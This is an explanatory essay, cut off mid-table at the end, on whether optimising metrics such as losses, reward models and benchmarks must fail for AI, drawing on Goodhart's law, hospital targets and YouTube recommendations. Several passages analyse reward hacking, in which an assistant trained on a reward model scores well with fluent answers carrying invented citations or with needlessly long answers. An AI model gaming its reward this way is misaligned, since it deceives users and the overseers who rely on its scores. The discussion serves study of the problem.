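# Is Reliance on Metrics a Fundamental Challenge for AI? The Arguments For and Against, and What They Share

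## What is claimed, and the terms needed to judge it

Developers build most modern AI systems by choosing a number and searching for a program that scores well on it. The number might be the share of medical scans that a program labels correctly, or the rating that people give a chatbot's answers. It seldom captures exactly what the developers want, such as a program that finds tumours in patients it has never seen, or answers that are true and useful. They use it because a computer can calculate it. Critics hold that substituting a number for the real goal must go wrong once the search becomes powerful enough. Others hold that it goes wrong under particular conditions, which engineers can look for and often change.

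The question takes its wording from Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky's paper *Reliance on metrics is a fundamental challenge for AI* (2022). They circulated a first version in 2020. They use real cases to argue that overemphasis on metrics does harm, and propose ways to limit that harm, so by "fundamental" they can hardly mean "hopeless". Other writers use the word for much stronger or weaker claims.

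### An exam and its marks

A goal is what the people concerned want to achieve, whether or not they can measure it. For example, a school wants its pupils to learn mathematics. Nobody can observe learning directly, so the school sets an exam and marks it. The mark is a metric, which is a number computed from observations and used to judge, select or train. When the school uses the mark in place of learning, for example to decide who moves up a class, the mark is also a proxy, which is a metric used in place of a goal that it tracks imperfectly. Some metrics are not proxies. If winning is all that anyone wants from a chess program, the number of games it wins under fair conditions measures the goal itself.

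An hour-long exam of standard problems does not measure whether a pupil can frame a problem that nobody has set before, or will remember the method next year. These are omitted features, meaning that they matter to the goal but the proxy does not measure them. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical paper on when maximising a proxy does harm, Neth (2026) points out that proxies can differ from goals in other ways. A mark might cover every topic but weight them badly, or it might record something that merely tends to accompany learning, such as hours spent in the library.

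Optimisation pressure also matters. It is how strongly a process selects or changes options to score well on a metric. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models it as a cut-off *c*. Only options that score at least *c* are kept, so raising *c* increases the pressure. A university that admits the top half of candidates by exam mark applies far less pressure than one that admits one in a thousand. This kind of selection does not change the candidates, but a teacher who spends the spring term on past papers does. The teaching may produce pupils with high marks and little understanding, a combination that was rare before.

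Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the claim that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. In the school, the regularity is that pupils with high marks know more mathematics. Proxy failure occurs when optimisation makes a proxy diverge from its goal. It comes in degrees: learning may rise more slowly than marks, stop rising, or fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak where further optimisation is useless for the goal, and strong where it is harmful. Neth uses "proxy failure" only for the harmful cases. The broader sense is more useful because much of the dispute is about which degree to expect.

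### How training works

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models, is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them, and training sets their values.

1. The training program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are bad. When a language model learns from ordinary text, the loss is high if the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next.
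2. The program works out, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. It moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch and repeats, often many thousands of times.
4. Developers then run the finished model on data that they kept aside.

Many tasks have no correct output for the model to copy, so developers use a reward instead of a loss. The model produces an output, some procedure scores it, and the training program changes the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The arithmetic differs, but a loss and a reward are both metrics, and training applies optimisation pressure to both.

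Step 4 tests the model on held-out data because a model can reach a low loss by memorising its examples, much as a pupil can learn last year's answers by heart. A good score on unseen data rules that out, but it doesn't show that the score was worth having. A pupil who has learned only a routine for one style of question will still do well on new questions in that style. The check therefore shows whether the model's score on the metric carries over to new data, but it doesn't measure the distance between the metric and the goal.

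Suppose a company wants an assistant whose answers are true and useful. Training the assistant requires far more ratings than people can supply, so the company collects a limited number of human judgements, typically choices between two answers to the same question. It uses these to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicting how people would judge them. The company then trains the assistant to produce answers that score higher.

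The reward model's score is two steps removed from the goal, because the model only approximates raters' judgments, and raters approve of answers that look right to them, which are not always right. A fluent answer with an invented citation might get both the rater's approval and a high score if the rater has no time to check the citation. When training leads to high scores in a way the designers did not intend, the result is called reward hacking.

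After training, developers use another metric, the score on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for comparing AI systems. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) summarizes the practice as splitting the data in two, allowing anything on the training part, and ranking the competing models on the test part. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), beating the best known score on a benchmark has become the main justification for a new method.

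Researchers keep the designs that score well on a benchmark and drop the rest, which is selection with a cut-off, as in university admissions. This makes the benchmark a target even if nobody trains on its questions. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper, states that such a test is valid only while the score correlates with the ability the test is meant to detect.

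### Three claims under one word

Someone who calls the reliance on metrics "fundamental" may be asserting any of these:

1. Incompleteness: every metric of a complex goal misses something.
2. Reversal: optimising the metric eventually makes the goal worse.
3. No remedy: nothing that people can do removes the problem.

Almost nobody disputes incompleteness, which is close to true by definition, since a measure that captured everything about its target would not be a proxy. Reversal is a much stronger claim, and it does not follow from incompleteness.

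Neth's example, applied to the school, shows why. Pupils have five hours a week to divide between topics on the exam and topics off it. Each hour on exam topics adds two units of learning, and each hour on other topics adds one. A school that cares only about marks puts all five hours into exam topics, which yields ten units, the most possible. Learning is maximised even though the exam leaves out topics that matter and the school optimises for marks as hard as it can, because an hour on the omitted topics always adds less than an hour on exam topics.

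Whether focusing on the exam makes things worse depends on the numbers. In another of Neth's examples, each further unit of skill takes twice as much effort as the one before, and tested and untested skill count equally. A school that starts with three units of each and pushes only the tested skill ends with about 4.25 units of tested skill and none of the other, so its total falls from six to about 4.25. A school that starts with two units of each ends in the same place, which is slightly better than the four it began with. If this second school uses up its pupils' spare effort before it cuts into the untested skill, its total rises to six before falling back to about 4.25.

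So whether a result is "worse" depends on what it is compared with. The exam left the second school better off than when it started, but worse off than at its peak, when it should have stopped. Someone deciding whether to use a metric needs the comparison with the start, while someone already using one needs to know where the peak is.

Random error can also make a metric incomplete without causing reversal. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that selection on any inexact metric also selects for its errors, and that this "cannot be avoided". Candidates with the very highest marks tend to be both able and lucky, so their ability is above average but lower than their marks suggest. This effect can be harmless even though it is unavoidable. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use "benign" for cases where the proxy becomes less informative among the options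 that survive selection but the goal keeps rising. If ability and luck follow bell curves and are unrelated, and ability has three times the variance of luck, their formula implies that about three quarters of each extra mark still reflects extra ability, even under very strict selection.

Reversal can also have a remedy. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a mathematical model in which, under stated conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that omits features of the goal leads to a bad outcome. The goal improves, however, if the machine leaves the omitted features as it found them, or if a person replaces the proxy at regular intervals and the machine neither wastes resources nor moves too fast. The harm came from leaving the proxy unrevised and the machine free to sacrifice the omitted features. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026)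 similarly finds that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe by maximising a flawed reward, but that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can use a flawed reward to improve on the present.

These remedies are hard to apply, and Neth is sceptical of most of them. Choosing the right replacement proxy requires knowing which features matter most at that moment, but people adopted a proxy because they could not measure those features. Stopping in time requires noticing that things are getting worse, but the damage may appear slowly or have some other cause. So the no-remedy claim could still be true of a particular system, but it needs a separate argument about what the people in charge can find out.

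### The two positions at their strongest

According to an in-principle argument, proxy failure follows from optimising any metric. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) gives probably the fullest recent version for AI. It argues that human intentions are vague and depend on context, so no formula captures them and every training objective is a proxy. Training does not fully achieve even the written objective, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite and the search stops early. As optimisation pressure rises, the search concentrates on models with extreme scores, and those scores consist more and more of error unless extreme errors are rarer than extreme success at the goal. Developers cannot find out in advance which is rarer without a formula for the goal, which nobody has, so they cannot locate the point at which more optimisation starts to do harm.

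The argument depends mostly on its last step. Maier and colleagues call the harmful outcome a "plausible default", which is a weaker claim than a proof, and they recommend a principled limit on optimisation, a remedy of sorts. They hold that metrics are incomplete, that optimising them will probably turn from helpful to harmful, and that there is no reliable warning of this reversal.

According to a contingency argument, proxy failure depends on conditions that may be absent or that people can change. Someone can hold this view and still take the risk seriously. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks, accepts that a correlation between proxy and goal in past data is poor evidence about what will happen once someone maximises the proxy. It denies that every proxy therefore becomes harmful, or that more optimisation always does harm, because the effect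 depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment. In practice, this means testing a proxy under the same optimisation pressure it will face in use. People who hold this view can add that reversal theorems often describe what happens in the limit, whereas every actual training run stops at some point. Neth, a critic of proxies, concedes that such theorems do not show how soon the harm arrives without further assumptions about the path of optimisation.

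The two sides disagree about whether anyone can detect the point at which further training starts to make answers worse. Those who think the problem is contingent can argue that developers don't need a formula for usefulness to do this, because they can have experts examine a few hundred answers at each stage of training and stop when the answers get worse. The other side can reply that expert judgement is another proxy, and that the errors to worry about are too rare to turn up in a few hundred answers or too subtle for the experts to catch. This reply looks weak for arithmetic, where answers are easy to check, and much stronger for advice whose effects take years to show.

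A single spectacular failure settles little, because both sides expect some. The in-principle side would have a stronger case with a proof whose assumptions all real systems must satisfy, or with experiments in which performance on the goal starts to fall across many different proxies and training methods and every fix only delays the decline. Evidence for the contingency side would include cases in which people optimised a proxy very hard and the goal, measured separately, kept improving. A condition that people can check beforehand and that correctly predicts which proxies will fail would be stronger evidence. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for a survey of how often real metrics have the extreme values that are dangerous according to their theory, which would be a step towards finding such a condition.

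All such evidence is hard to obtain because showing that a goal got worse requires measuring it, and people use proxies when the goal is hard to measure. Researchers get around this by treating a slower or more expensive metric as the goal and checking whether the proxy drifts away from it. This works well enough for what that metric covers, but the experiment will miss any decline in what both metrics omit.

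## Targets in government and firms, 1975 to 2006

Economists and social scientists were arguing about failing metrics long before reward models existed. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, gave a talk in Sydney about Britain's attempts to manage its money supply, roughly the total of cash and bank deposits. The money supply had moved fairly steadily with incomes and prices, so officials hoped that restraining it would also restrain inflation. But each measure of money they targeted soon lost its relationship to incomes or inflation, according to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*.

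Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". He later called this "a throwaway line in a speech" in an interview in Radix UK's *Big data*.

McIntyre (2000) quotes an encyclopaedia's explanation of the monetary case, which is that financial institutions can easily invent new kinds of assets. Suppose people spend £400 a year for every £100 in the bank accounts that the official measure counts. The authorities reduce those accounts to £90 and expect spending to fall to £360. Banks respond with a new account that falls outside the definition, and customers move £10 into it. The authorities have met their target, but people still spend £400.

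Goodhart's fuller explanation, quoted in *What Is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999), was that past relationships depended on the policy of the time, so a change of policy left "no guarantee of their exact continuation". He was warning about relying on old data, which is much weaker than predicting that every target will fail.

### Related ideas from the same years

Robert Lucas, an American economist, made a similar criticism of economic forecasting in 1976. Forecasters' equations summarised how people had behaved under past policies. If unemployment had been low in years of high inflation, a government might try to create jobs by letting prices rise. But workers who see the policy coming will ask for higher wages, and the extra jobs may not appear. Steele considers Lucas less pessimistic than Goodhart, because Lucas thought a forecast could still hold if it accounted for how people would react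 to the new policy. This is an early contingency argument, but it requires someone to predict the reaction, which is hard when people respond by inventing something, such as a new kind of bank account.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, wrote about social statistics such as test scores. His law, from a 1976 paper, is that the more people use an indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more likely the indicator is to corrupt the process it monitors. Goodhart had said nothing like this last part. According to *Holding accountability to account*, Campbell was concerned with systems of reward and punishment, in which people have a motive to look more competent than they are. He thought tests could be valuable indicators while teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value once the scores became the aim.

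In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr observed that universities hope professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research. A professor who neglects teaching is therefore responding sensibly to what the university rewards. Kerr partly blamed managers' liking for simple, objective criteria, and advised them to find out what behaviour they were rewarding and change the rewards. This advice treats the problem as a correctable mistake, which is easier to accept when the employer has some way of recognising good teaching.

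### How the law became stronger

The version most people know comes from a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was following Keith Hoskin, who had attributed much the same thought to Goodhart a year earlier. McIntyre describes her wording as more succinct and more general. It is also a considerably stronger claim:

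- Goodhart described a tendency, whereas Strathern's sentence allows no exceptions.
- Goodhart made collapse depend on pressure, which can be light or heavy. In Strathern's wording it is enough that the measure becomes a target.
- Goodhart was talking about a relationship between two quantities, such as money and prices. Strathern's sentence covers any measure at all, including a direct measure of what people want.

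In *goodhart as epistemologist*, published in Back of Mind, Dan Davies argues against the broader wording. A health service that wants to eliminate smallpox can target the number of infections, and that number remains a very good measure of its success. The service is not inferring one quantity from another, so Goodhart's original statement does not apply.

A reader of Davies's follow-up, Back of Mind's *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, objects that health workers can count only the cases they detect or report, so an official could lower the count by testing less. This is a good objection, because even a measure that looks direct usually depends on a relationship that pressure could break. But pressure need not break it. The campaign against smallpox eliminated the disease, and it offered rewards for reporting cases, which gave people a reason to find infections.

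Strathern's example is milder than her famous sentence. She wrote that the more students are expected to get an upper second-class degree, the less useful the degree becomes for distinguishing between them. That could happen even if all of them had learned more. A measure can therefore stop being useful for ranking people even as progress toward the goal improves, which is close to what Majka and El-Mhamdi call the benign case. In these statements, only Campbell says outright that using an indicator tends to damage what it is supposed to monitor.

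### Hospital targets in England

From 2001 the government published a star rating for each health service organisation, or trust, in England, including those that ran hospitals. The rating combined results on about 50 kinds of targets into one score. Managers whose trusts did badly faced public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares this regime of "targets and terror" with Soviet planning and uses the Soviet record to distinguish three kinds of gaming.

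- Ratchet effects arise when planners base next year's target on this year's result, so managers avoid doing too well. A wise Soviet director, on one account, would fulfil the plan by 105 per cent but never by 125. Earlier researchers had found the same effect in English health service cost targets in the 1990s.
- Threshold effects crowd performance around the target. Those below it have a reason to improve, and those above it have a reason to let things slip. English ambulance trusts aimed to reach 75 per cent of the most urgent calls within eight minutes, but not to exceed that share. Critics alleged that some managed it by moving depots from the countryside into towns.
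- Output distortions occur when people reach a target by neglecting something that it leaves out. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a consequence.

Inspectors also found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had altered their recorded response times to bring them under eight minutes. Accurate records would show the number of calls falling unevenly as response times get longer, but some trusts' records had a suspicious spike at eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours of entry.

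By March 2003 hardly any patients in England were recorded as waiting more than a year for a planned admission. The share waiting that long was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, none of which used star ratings. This comparison is better evidence than a before-and-after figure, but it still relies on the hospitals' own records.

Patients reported longer waits in emergency departments than the official figures showed. In 2002–03, according to official figures, 139 of 158 hospital trusts saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but only 69 per cent of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96 per cent and the survey figure was 77 per cent. A gap of about 20 points is hard to dismiss, even though patients may misremember and the 90 per cent figure describes most trusts rather than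 a national average.

However, the survey figure also rose by eight points, so waits were apparently getting shorter even though the official figures overstated how short they were. The National Audit Office found that patients became more satisfied as they spent less time in emergency departments. This is evidence that some of the official gains were real, though it does not prove that the targets caused the improvement.

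Bevan and Hood conclude that nobody knew how much of the reported improvement was genuine, or how much worse care had become where no target applied. Nobody had systematically audited the data, much of which came from the organisations under assessment. In the studies they cite, estimates of the share of organisations that gamed their targets range from 7 to 33 per cent. Another study found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the quality of its adult critical care.

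Bevan and Hood still do not call for an end to targets. They argue that for targets to work, either most staff must be honest and remain so under pressure, or good measures must cover most of what matters. They doubt that England met these conditions. They recommend regular data audits, in-person inspections and some uncertainty about what inspectors will check, which they expect would reduce gaming but not eliminate it.

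### A worker with two tasks

The eye clinic did the work its targets measured at the expense of work that no target covered. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom had analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), using a mathematical model of how an employer should pay someone with several tasks. In the model's simplest form, a worker spends *a* hours on a task the employer can measure and *b* hours on one the employer cannot. A teacher, for instance, might divide lesson time between teaching tested skills and encouraging curiosity about the subject. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of *r* for each unit of measured output.

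Suppose both tasks are equally tiring per hour, and the worker is willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed wage. If *r* is above zero, moving an hour from the unmeasured task to the measured one earns the worker more money for the same effort, so the worker moves every hour, however small the bonus. If *r* is zero, the worker has no reason to favour either task and might as well divide the time as the employer asks.

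The employer can therefore pay a fixed wage and get balanced work, or pay a bonus and perhaps get harder work on the measured task alone. If the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, a fixed wage is better than any bonus, even when the worker doesn't mind risk. Economists had usually explained weak bonuses by workers' dislike of risky pay.

Whether a bonus does harm depends on the value of what the worker gives up. Suppose the worker splits ten hours between a measured task (*a* hours) and an unmeasured one (*b* hours). For one employer, value is the square root of *ab*, so each task is useless without the other. For a second employer, value is *a* + 0.2*b*, so an unmeasured hour is worth a fifth of a measured one.

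| Value of the work | 5 measured, 5 unmeasured | 8 measured, 2 unmeasured | 10 measured, 0 unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of *ab* | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| *a* + 0.2*b* | 6 | 8.4 | 10 |

If the worker starts with an even split, a bonus on *a* alone cuts the value from 5 to 0 in the first case and raises it from 6 to 10 in the second, even though the metric, the bonus and the worker's response are the same in both. The bonus would still help in the second case if the 0.2 were any other number below 1, for the same reason that Neth's school could safely spend all its time on exam topics.

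These results are starker than they would be in most workplaces, partly because the worker is assumed to treat all hours as interchangeable, which lets a tiny bonus have a large effect. Someone who dislikes doing one thing all day, or takes pride in the unmeasured task, might move only one hour to the measured task. In the square-root case, the value would then fall from 5 to about 4.9, which many employers would hardly notice.

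The example also assumes the worker always works ten hours in total. If a bonus led the worker to add three measured hours and keep all five unmeasured ones, the square-root value would rise to about 6.3. Getting more effort is probably the best reason to pay a bonus, since the employer in the *a* + 0.2*b* case could have asked for ten measured hours at a fixed wage.

Bevan and Hood conclude from the model that neither a few good measures nor a larger set of poor ones will eliminate serious distortion. But Holmström and Milgrom also showed that employers can give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the first person doesn't pull time away from unmeasured work. Firms may also use more varied performance measures. Either way, the employer still has to judge how much the unmeasured work matters.

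### Inflation targets

Central banks responded to the failure of money-supply targets by changing what they targeted. New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 began modern inflation targeting, in which the central bank adjusts policy to keep the rise in consumer prices near a stated rate. According to the blog Back of Mind, Goodhart was one of the international advisers on drafting the act. The blog gives no source, so the claim should be treated with caution, though it would fit with him objecting to a particular use of statistics rather than to targets in general.

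Inflation targeting has lasted for more than three decades, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Strathern's sentence. Davies attributes this to central banks targeting inflation itself instead of something they believed was related to it. Who produces the number probably matters too. Another of his readers points out that it would be a mistake to let a central bank compile the inflation statistics by which others judge it. English hospitals, however, supplied much of the data for their own ratings.

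A regularity can also disappear because control is succeeding. In a house with a perfect thermostat, the boiler burns more fuel on cold days but the indoor temperature never changes, so fuel use and indoor temperature are uncorrelated even though the boiler heats the house. Similarly, a central bank that offset every disturbance would leave little visible relationship between its interest rate and inflation. A collapsed correlation is therefore weak evidence that a proxy has failed, unless someone also checks what happened to the goal.

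Inflation targeting also leaves things out. Consumer price indices are imperfect, and a central bank could hit its target while unemployment rose. One reader of Back of Mind suspects that targeting two per cent inflation is weakening its relationship with a good economy. Davies's advice to target what you care about is hard to follow in education, too. He thinks that "teaching to the test" really means failing to test for the outcomes you want, but the same reader replies that much of what people want from education is impossible to test, especially on a national scale.

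### When people cannot improve the figure

The statistician Donald Wheeler listed three ways people can respond to a target, and credited the list to the management writer Brian Joiner, according to Lean Blog's *We Got Gamed (Lab Specimen Batch Sizes)* (2007). People can improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. Hunter's *Distorting the System, Distorting the Data or Improving the System* gives the example of a software firm that wants to fix bugs faster. The firm could find out why bugs occur, stop all new development and put everyone on quick fixes, or refuse to start the clock until a customer has completed a form.

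Cedric Chin revives Wheeler's argument for a business audience in Commoncog's *Becoming Data Driven, From First Principles*. He argues that managers often cannot tell whether their actions have improved a figure, because most figures go up and down anyway. If their superiors demand better numbers regardless, managers can only distort the system or the data.

Wheeler's way of separating real changes from routine ones needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose an emergency department sees 84, 88, 83, 87, 85 and 83 per cent of its patients on time over six weeks. The average is 85, and the average week-to-week change is 3.4 points. Multiplying that change by 2.66 gives about 9, so any result within 9 points of the average, from 76 to 94, counts as routine. A real chart would normally use more weeks. A manager who demands 90 per cent will occasionally get it without any improvement, and will demand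 explanations for bad weeks that have no particular cause. A target of 95 is outside the range, so the department is unlikely to reach it honestly unless it changes how it works.

Chin's remedies follow from the three responses. In Commoncog's *Help Your Business People Become More Data Driven*, he suggests giving people enough slack to improve the system, and making both the system and the data hard to distort. This contingency argument helps explain some of what happened in England, where an ambulance trust without the crews to reach a village in eight minutes could still alter the recorded time.

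Lack of means cannot be the whole explanation. Hunter observes that improving a system is often much harder than distorting it, so people who could improve it honestly may still be tempted to distort it. Wheeler's argument also explains false records better than neglected tasks. The worker in Holmström and Milgrom's model can improve the measured task and does so honestly, but the unmeasured task still suffers. Preventing this neglect requires some way of noticing it. At the eye hospital, clinical incident forms provided the evidence that patients had lost their vision, while the waiting-time figures for new patients showed that the hospital had met its target.

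## The claim reaches AI, 2016 to 2022

Different things go wrong with the bank that invents a new kind of account, the hospital that cancels follow-up appointments and the exam candidate who gets lucky, but people cite all three as examples of one law. AI researchers took on this confusion along with the worry about metrics. In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed that AI systems should choose at random among good options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. Thomas and Uminsky cite her proposal as a sign of how worrying the problem had become, and they note that the system performs somewhat worse and that someone has to know which range of actions is safe to choose from. Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends on what is likely to go wrong.

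### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimising a proxy can weaken its connection with the goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional mechanism explains the lucky exam candidates, since selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. Suppose a developer tests 100 image classifiers on 100 pictures each, and every classifier would label 80 per cent of new pictures correctly. If the classifiers make unrelated mistakes, chance alone will give the best of them a score of about 90 per cent, even though it is no more accurate than the rest. With 10,000 test pictures, the top score would be only about 81 per cent.

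The extremal case arises when selecting for very high scores leads to situations unlike those in which the relationship was observed. Often the proxy is a simplification that works well over an ordinary range. Suppose that the usefulness of an answer *x* hundred words long is 10*x* − *x*², which gives 9 at 100 words, 16 at 200 and 21 at 300. Raters have judged only answers of these three lengths, and a reward model learns the straight line 6*x* + 3.3 from their judgements. Its error at these lengths is never more than about 0.7, but for an answer of 1,000 words it predicts a usefulness of about 63 when the true value is zero. Training an assistant on this reward model would first improve its answers and then make them much longer than 500 words, the most useful length. In a second version, the relationship itself changes at some boundary, as when a wind gauge starts to read too low because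 the wind is too strong for it.

The causal case requires someone to act on the world in a way that changes the relationship. Thomas and Uminsky describe a study of medical records in which accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies were among the best predictors of a future stroke. The researchers had no direct data on strokes, only records of who had gone to a doctor, received the tests and left with a stroke code on their chart, so their model was largely identifying people who use a lot of health care. A hospital that used the model's risk score to measure its patients' health could lower the score by cancelling colonoscopies, without preventing any strokes. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. They also describe interventions on a shared cause. For example, a teacher who trains general test-taking skill may raise pupils' marks on two tests and make each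 test a poorer guide to the other.

In the adversarial case, another person or system has different aims from whoever uses the metric. Recommendation algorithms rank videos and products partly by popularity, and Thomas and Uminsky point to markets where people buy fake clicks, reviews and followers to climb those rankings. The other party may have had its own aims all along, or the reward may create the motive. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British bounty on dead ones.

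Only the regressional mechanism follows simply from selecting on an inexact metric. Even so, the error has to vary between options, since a thermometer that always reads two degrees high still identifies the warmest room. The goal can also keep rising while the metric exaggerates the rise, as in the benign cases Majka and El-Mhamdi describe. The extremal mechanism requires the relationship between metric and goal to change outside the familiar range, and enough optimization pressure to go beyond it. The causal mechanism requires an intervention on something other than the goal, and the adversarial mechanism requires someone with different aims and the means to pursue them.

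This seems to support the contingency side, but only up to a point. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that AI makes optimisation more powerful, and more power makes some of these conditions easier to meet. A stronger search goes further from ordinary cases, and a more capable system has more ways to change the metric directly. A proxy that an engineer has found safe for one system may therefore be unsafe for a more capable one.

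### Thomas and Uminsky's argument

Thomas and Uminsky reach a broader conclusion by a shorter route. Their argument comes to something like this:

1. Any metric is only a proxy for what people really care about.
2. People will game metrics, especially when a lot depends on them.
3. Metrics favour the short term, because clicks and quarterly earnings are easier to measure than trust.
4. A measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure.
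5. Training a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) means adjusting it to reduce a loss, so in deep learning a measure is the target by definition.
6. Therefore AI heightens the risks of relying on metrics, and optimising them produces outcomes that are far from optimal.

Near the beginning, the paper claims that optimising metrics has bad results. By the end, it claims only that "solely optimizing metrics" does, which is much easier to defend.

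Thomas and Uminsky support the second premise with evidence from American schools as well as the English hospital targets. When officials made pupils' test scores the main measure of teachers, teachers and principals in several states altered the scores. The cheating also harmed honest teachers, who Thomas and Uminsky warn can lose their jobs because of it. If one teacher reports a class's average of 60 as 75, and the next raises the true average to 65, the records show a fall of ten points.

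Their main business example for the third premise is Wells Fargo, an American bank that treated the number of products it sold to each customer as a sign of lasting relationships. Under intense pressure to sell, employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent. The example supports the premise about gaming at least as well as the one about short-termism. They also cite SoftBank, a Japanese telecoms company that measures performance over three time horizons, which suggests that short-termism is more a habit than a necessity.

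Thomas and Uminsky add that much online data comes from settings designed to exploit people's impulses. In a study they cite, researchers found manipulative design features on 1,254 of about 11,000 shopping websites. A click on such a site is poor evidence of what the customer wanted. Thomas and Uminsky accept that this problem lies in how websites are currently designed and is not inherent in metrics.

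### Is being a training target enough?

Premises 4 and 5 make the argument specific to AI, and they fit together badly. Goodhart's regularity broke down in 1970s Britain because banks and their customers responded to the policy. Ordinary training on fixed examples involves no such response. A photograph labeled "cat" still shows a cat however many times a network trains on it, and the network cannot alter the label or invent a new kind of picture that counts as a cat.

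The training loss becomes a poor guide when a network memorises its examples, but developers expect this and judge the model on held-out data instead. No one can work out from the definition of training whether the held-out score, or performance on the goal itself, will stop improving.

Training a model to improve a measure often also improves what the measure stands for. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested image classifiers on photographs that none of the developers had used. AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, labelled 44 per cent of them correctly, and the best networks available by 2018 labelled 72 per cent correctly. All of these networks were trained to reduce a loss, so the improvement suggests that using a measure as a training target is not enough to break its connection to the goal.

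Thomas and Uminsky can be read more charitably, because they infer only an "increased likelihood" that AI heightens whatever risks metrics carry. Training applies strong optimisation pressure, so a weakness that a human manager might never exploit can matter. They mention a copy of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when the rules allowed it. On this reading the fifth premise is true and useful, but it shows only that training applies this pressure. Someone still has to show that a particular proxy has a weakness that optimisation can exploit, and that is a contingency argument.

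Neither of them wants to give up metrics. Thomas writes "I am not opposed to metrics" in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019), the blog post that grew into the paper. The paper recommends using several metrics, combining them with qualitative accounts and involving the people affected. The argument therefore depends largely on whether the real cases show that the harm is common and serious enough to need these safeguards.

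### Software that grades essays

At least 22 American states were using software to grade essays when Thomas and Uminsky wrote their paper. The software mostly measures sentence length, vocabulary, spelling and grammar. It cannot assess creativity, and apparently it cannot detect nonsense, because computer-generated gibberish made of sophisticated words scores well.

The nonsense essays prove that the software can be fooled, but not that students take advantage of this. For evidence about real candidates, Thomas and Uminsky rely on a 2018 study of the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate courses. The software gave essays from mainland China higher scores than expert graders did, and Thomas and Uminsky suggest that the students may have memorised chunks of text. They may well have, but candidates who wrote long, correct and poorly argued essays of their own would produce the same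 gap. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the software and the experts reward different things than that anyone gamed the software.

Premise 5 has little to do with this case, because a hand-written formula that used the same features would have the same flaw without any training. The harm comes from an omitted feature, and possibly from writers who have noticed the omission. The case also shows a way to find such problems, since the testing organisation could compare the software's scores with those that experts gave the same essays. This comparison is expensive, but possible for a sample.

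### YouTube and watch time

Google said in a 2012 blog post that it took the hours people spent on YouTube as a sign of how happy they were with it. Guillaume Chaslot, an engineer who had worked on YouTube, argued that this rewarded conspiracy theories, because a viewer who comes to believe that all other media are lying will keep watching YouTube. Thomas and Uminsky adopt his account and count radicalisation among the most alarming results of overemphasising metrics. They also quote the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who compared the site's recommendations to a school cafeteria that serves children ever more sugar, fat and salt.

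Some of this evidence was weak. In one week of April 2019, Chaslot collected data on 84,695 videos and found that YouTube recommended one by the state broadcaster Russia Today from an unusually large number of other channels. He took this as a sign that Russians had learned to manipulate the algorithm. However, the video had only about 55,000 views, and the number of recommendations does not show what caused them.

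*Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* reports more troubling evidence from a preregistered study, which confirmed that the recommender could promote conspiracy content even after fairly innocuous searches. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, found that six of the seven studies on extremist material implicated the recommender. One of them found extremist videos within two clicks of videos that governments and charities had made to counter extremism.

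In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) examined whether people actually take paths to extremist videos, rather than just whether such paths exist. They recruited 1,181 Americans to install a browser extension that recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them between July and December 2020. The researchers had lists of "extremist" channels, such as those of white supremacists, and of "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. The "alternative" list was broad enough to include Joe Rogan's channel.

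They then counted "rabbit hole" events, in which a recommendation moved someone towards more extreme material they had not signed up for. Their definition has four conditions, and each row of the table adds one to those above it.

| Condition | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
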